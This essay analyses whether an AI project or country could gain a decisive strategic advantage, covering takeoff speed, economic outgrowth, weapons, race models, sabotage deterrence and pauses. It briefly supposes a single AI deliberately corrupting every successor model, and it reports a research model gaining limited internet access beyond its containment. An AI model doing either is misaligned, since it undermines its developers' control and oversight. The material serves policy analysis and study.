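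A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that the bond equation has no boundary between slow and fast growth. If the growth rate m is 10% a year, y doubles every seven years. If m is 1,000% a year, y doubles every 25 days, and m can take any value in between. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore depends on his guess about how research gets harder, which is not in the equation.

Drawing on the economics of innovation, Hanson treats farming and industry as the closest precedents for AI. His models predict gradual development in which most innovations spread among many actors. According to conversation notes published by Open Philanthropy (2016), he does not rule out a massive rise in growth rates but considers it very unlikely that a single superintelligent AI would cause one.

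Events so far fit Hanson better. Several companies have advanced almost together by copying each other's methods, and AI's help with research has grown without stalling or setting off runaway progress. But by Sotala's account, Yudkowsky also allowed that researchers might smoothly improve an AI up to average human ability. He ruled out an equally smooth rise from there to mildly superhuman ability, and AI is only now entering that range in its ability to do research.

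### A short lead in a fast world

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argued that one project could win even if takeoff was gradual. Kokotajlo thought a 30-year lead during the Industrial Revolution would have been enough to conquer the world. Steamships with iron hulls made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade, and he guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the entire world of 1910. He assumed that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, the lead needed shrinks to between about four months and three years. Technology projects often have leads of that size, so he gave at least a 30% chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive advantage.

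He later said in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that the argument was wrong because he had confused a lead in time with a lead in ideas. Suppose rivals find ten ideas a year and the leader has 30 secret ones, which puts it three years ahead. If discovery speeds up tenfold, rivals can find 30 ideas in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader now needs 300 secret ideas, which would have been a 30-year lead at the old pace. No country built such a lead during the Industrial Revolution.

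Kokotajlo compares two rivals that make all their own discoveries to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The cars stay three seconds apart as they accelerate. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks sharply.

He made an exception for a company that did about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, which he thought would probably gain a decisive advantage. OpenAI and Anthropic together used only about 15–20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but that share is growing, and their share of the relevant research may be larger than their share of compute.

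### Keeping the secret

Kokotajlo notes that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still needed four more years to build its first bomb. A thief who steals an AI model, by contrast, gets the finished product. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, on which a company at the top level could withstand a priority operation by a powerful state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and no fix would raise them to level four or five within a few months.

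A commenter in the forum discussion *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* predicts far fewer leaks once AI does the research, because no human would know the sensitive details and no human spy could join a workforce of AIs. Even a small country could then outgrow the rest of the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. But the leading company would first have to protect its methods while its staff still know them, which is when its lead is smallest.

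### Outgrowing everyone else

Economic growth offers a route to dominance that needs no attack. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the idea that AGI and robots would let countries turn output directly into more labour. More labour produces more output, so growth could keep speeding up. The piece illustrates this with the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

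where Y is a country's output, Y₀ its starting output and k a constant. A bigger economy grows faster. Suppose a leader with 55% of world output starts out growing at 5.5% a year, and everyone else, with 45%, at 4.5%. The leader's share reaches 60% after ten years, 69% after 15 and 96% after 18.

Trade makes it harder for a single country to outgrow the rest of the world. If all the others trade freely, they grow like one large economy, so the leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow them. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A share of a quarter can't rise eightfold, but an eightfold rise in the ratio of US output to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3, would bring the US share to 73%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

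Cutting off rivals would also set a country back, because no country makes everything it needs. Without ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, the United States would have to rediscover decades of engineering. Forethought imagines a sudden break that cuts every country's output to a third. A country with more than half of the world's output would keep that share, and if its output then doubled every year, it would return to its earlier level in about 19 months.

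Forethought finds the spread of technology a more convincing objection. AI that can think but not build is most valuable when combined with factories, materials and manual workers, most of which are outside the United States. American AI might teach workers in a German factory to build robots, and Germany would then have robots that could build more. US companies would compete to make such sales. To stop them, the US government would have to accept lower national income now in exchange for a larger share of the world economy later.

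Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. The most likely version is a US-led bloc that extends today's chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. Some countries might refuse to join, however, because they foresee that part of the bloc could later exclude them. If 51 of 100 equal economies can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can outgrow the remaining 25. A common ideology or binding commitments might reassure potential members.

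This route depends on growth so fast that world output eventually doubles every couple of years or less. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. The route also requires machines that automate physical work, so a company could have a superhuman AI researcher for years before its country's economy outgrew any other.

### Weapons and nuclear deterrence

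A military advantage might come sooner. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects such claims. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence to be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country that alone had it to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The weapons they have in mind include advanced drone swarms, new forms of electromagnetic pulse and decisive cyber weapons, according to Mowshowitz's *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*.

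A leader in AI would have to neutralise a nuclear power's missiles to dominate it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports fears that AI could find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. It also reports a reply from the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat these methods and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures.

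Simple arithmetic supports Fearon on missile defence. If a country launches 200 warheads and the defence has an independent 99% chance of stopping each one, it stops all 200 only 13% of the time. At 99.9% per warhead, it stops them all 82% of the time, which still leaves almost a one-in-five chance of losing a city. A cyberattack on the launch system could disable every missile at once, but the attacker would be risking its cities on a method it could never fully test.

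Turning a weapon design into military power also takes time, because the weapon has to be procured and manufactured, and armies have to learn to use it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and think AI is unlikely to bring rapid military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, and slow progress in robotics limits how fast AI could build them. A country six months ahead might have designed a winning arsenal but not yet built it when its rivals catch up.

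A company could try politics instead. Christiano agreed with Kokotajlo that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight its own government if it could use AI to help it gain control of that government through lobbying and activism. That route needs no factories and would be hard for outsiders to see. It is also the hardest to assess, because political influence can't be measured the way warheads or output can.

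### Who would control the winning AI?

Whoever controls the AI would hold the decisive advantage, but the fast takeoff that would create a large lead would also make the AI harder to control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing makes development twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next replaces it. They see this as a reason to doubt that any country would gain a decisive advantage, even if an intelligence explosion is likely. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that a single AI with goals its makers didn't intend could deliberately corrupt every AI that followed it.

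Rendall and colleagues conclude that the winner of a race might be the AI itself. A state that believed this would have much less reason to race, because winning could be as dangerous to it as losing to its rival.

### Models of a race

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the classic model of this problem in 2016. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1, and a higher s slows the team down. The fastest team builds the AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. For each team, winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

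Suppose two teams know each other's abilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, in the same units as safety. To overtake, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth slightly less than s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The follower holds back only if

s ≤ Δ / e

If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity or doubling the lead cuts that chance to 60%. A close race between bitter rivals is therefore the most dangerous. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) notes another result from the model, that teams may cut safety further when they know too much about a rival's progress.

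In this model, a disaster is no worse than losing when enmity is at its maximum, but Roussel and colleagues model cases where it is much worse. A state in their model either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pauses to maximise safety. C is the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win.

A simplified case shows why C matters. Suppose two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and a state that races always beats one that pauses. If both pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning safely, which is worth 0.5. Racing while the other pauses is worth 0.85 − 0.15 × C. If C is above 2.3, each state does better by pausing as long as the other does. Human extinction would surely be more than 2.3 times as bad as a safe victory would be good, so both states would prefer a joint pause. But if one state races anyway, the 15% risk exists either way, and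 the other would only give up its chance of winning by pausing.

The full model also covers unequal rivals. A leader with a comfortable margin may pause while the follower races because it sees its only chance to overtake. Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible makes pausing more attractive to both, because neither can be confident that racing would succeed.

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) analyses the decision to start RSI when a rival faces the same choice. Starting gives a player a benefit of 1 but causes expected damage of r to both players. The table shows one player's payoffs.

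| Damage r from one start | Does a second start add the same damage again? | Both start | Only you start | Only your rival starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Yes | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0.75 | Yes | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 1.5 | Yes | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 1.5 | No | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

If the damage is 0.25, both players start and both gain. If it is 0.75, each player does better by starting, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had started. This is the prisoner's dilemma people often have in mind when they call an AI race inevitable. If the damage is 1.5 and adds up, starting hurts even the player who starts, so neither should.

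The last row describes a danger that two projects share completely: RSI might always end in catastrophe or never do so, and nobody knows which. A second project then adds no risk once the first has started. Each project does best to hold back if its rival does, but if the rival starts, it may as well start too and take the benefit. Conitzer compares this to two tenants who like candles and live in a house that may be extremely flammable, where either one's candle could burn the house down. It would be strange for both to light candles, unless they had always burned tiny ones safely and then found that the shops sold only huge ones. AI companies may similarly keep pushing ahead out of habit after doing so has become far more dangerous.

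Conitzer expects the risks from two projects to fall somewhere between fully shared and fully additive. If a second project adds a fraction a of the first one's damage, joining a rival who has already started is worthwhile only when a × r is below 1. With r at 1.5, the second project must add less than two thirds of the first one's damage. With r at 10, it must add less than a tenth. "They will do it anyway" is therefore a weak argument for anyone who thinks the danger is very large, unless a second attempt would add almost nothing to it.

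These payoffs include no separate loss from letting a rival dominate you. If that would lower your payoff by another 5, joining the race is the better choice whenever a × r is below 6. Belief in a decisive advantage can therefore keep two players racing even when both consider it reckless. Conversely, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint is worth 3. Doubts about whether the winner could dominate lower the value of racing alone to 3, so racing is no longer the better choice against a rival who holds back.

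Rendall and colleagues judged in October 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. But critics of a moratorium point to Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. One company's plan is weak evidence of a national race, but a declared American race could persuade China's government to start one.

### Deterrence by sabotage

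A state that fears a rival's decisive advantage may try to stop the rival's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, proposed using that fear as a deterrent, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise it, no state would try to build superintelligence because each would expect its rivals to use covert sabotage, open cyberattacks or physical strikes to derail the project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think threatening sabotage costs less and is less likely to fail than spending enormous sums on a race.

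MAIM, whose name echoes mutual assured destruction, requires a state to recognise a dangerous project before it succeeds. Nuclear deterrence instead threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone can see. Rendall and colleagues stress that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's own records, could only roughly estimate how much progress there had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would have to make the same judgement from outside, and satellite images could show it a new data centre but not a better algorithm running in an old one.

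Different estimates of the danger could lead to war. Suppose a government counts a rival's dominance as a loss of 100 and a strike, with the fighting that might follow, as a loss of 20. It should strike once it puts the chance of dominance above 20%. If it puts that chance at 30% but its rival puts it at 10%, the rival will carry on because it expects no attack, and the government will strike. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race, although they think carefully designed deterrence might help. Rendall and colleagues add that even unfounded fears of a disarming strike could make states quick to use their weapons in a crisis.

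A strike might also fail, because a model's parameters fit on ordinary storage and a company can keep copies in many places. Losing a large data centre would slow the company down, but it could restart elsewhere. MAIM is more convincing as a warning about what frightened states might do than as a stable arrangement between them. The warning still counts against Bostrom's second premise, since a leader would face the strongest attempts at sabotage just as its lead was becoming decisive.

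### Pauses, pacing and bans

Companies have shown that they can pause training, at least briefly. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. Axios had reported in August that the company was pausing some reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

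The frontier usually gains less than half an ECI point in 11 days. The September pause followed a failure of OpenAI's own containment, and it was too short to show whether a company would stop for long enough to fall behind. A developer with a two-month lead can pause for about two months before its closest rival catches up. Similarly, in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the size of a leader's lead limits how much safety it can add without losing first place.

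Longer pauses therefore need several companies to stop together. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher. Aligning it means making it reliably pursue the goals they intend. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz has seen no plan likely to make superintelligence go well if someone builds it in 2027.

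"Pacing" means slowing frontier AI progress without stopping it. The AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for US rules in August 2026. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several possible restrictions on RSI, including a monthly limit on capability gains and mandatory pauses at set capability levels. A limit of one ECI point a month would hold progress slightly below its average rate since late 2024. The limit would have to cover models that companies use only internally. Otherwise, a company could keep its releases within the limit while its internal research accelerated.

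The proposed US law, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, goes further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, published by Reason in November. Casar has since called a narrower ban on RSI a priority for the next Congress. The effect of such a ban would depend on how it defined RSI. A ban on any AI that helps to build its successor would outlaw what every frontier developer already does, while a company could avoid a ban on fully autonomous self-improvement by having one employee approve each step.

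Roussel and colleagues cite polls in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable. The main objection to the US halting development alone is that China would benefit. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. If Chinese developers were still seven months behind when American development stopped, and kept their present pace, they would catch up seven months later. They would probably take longer, because they learn partly from American models and methods, unless they stole unreleased models from US companies. A longer halt would need China's agreement, and some way for each country to check that the other was not training models in secret.
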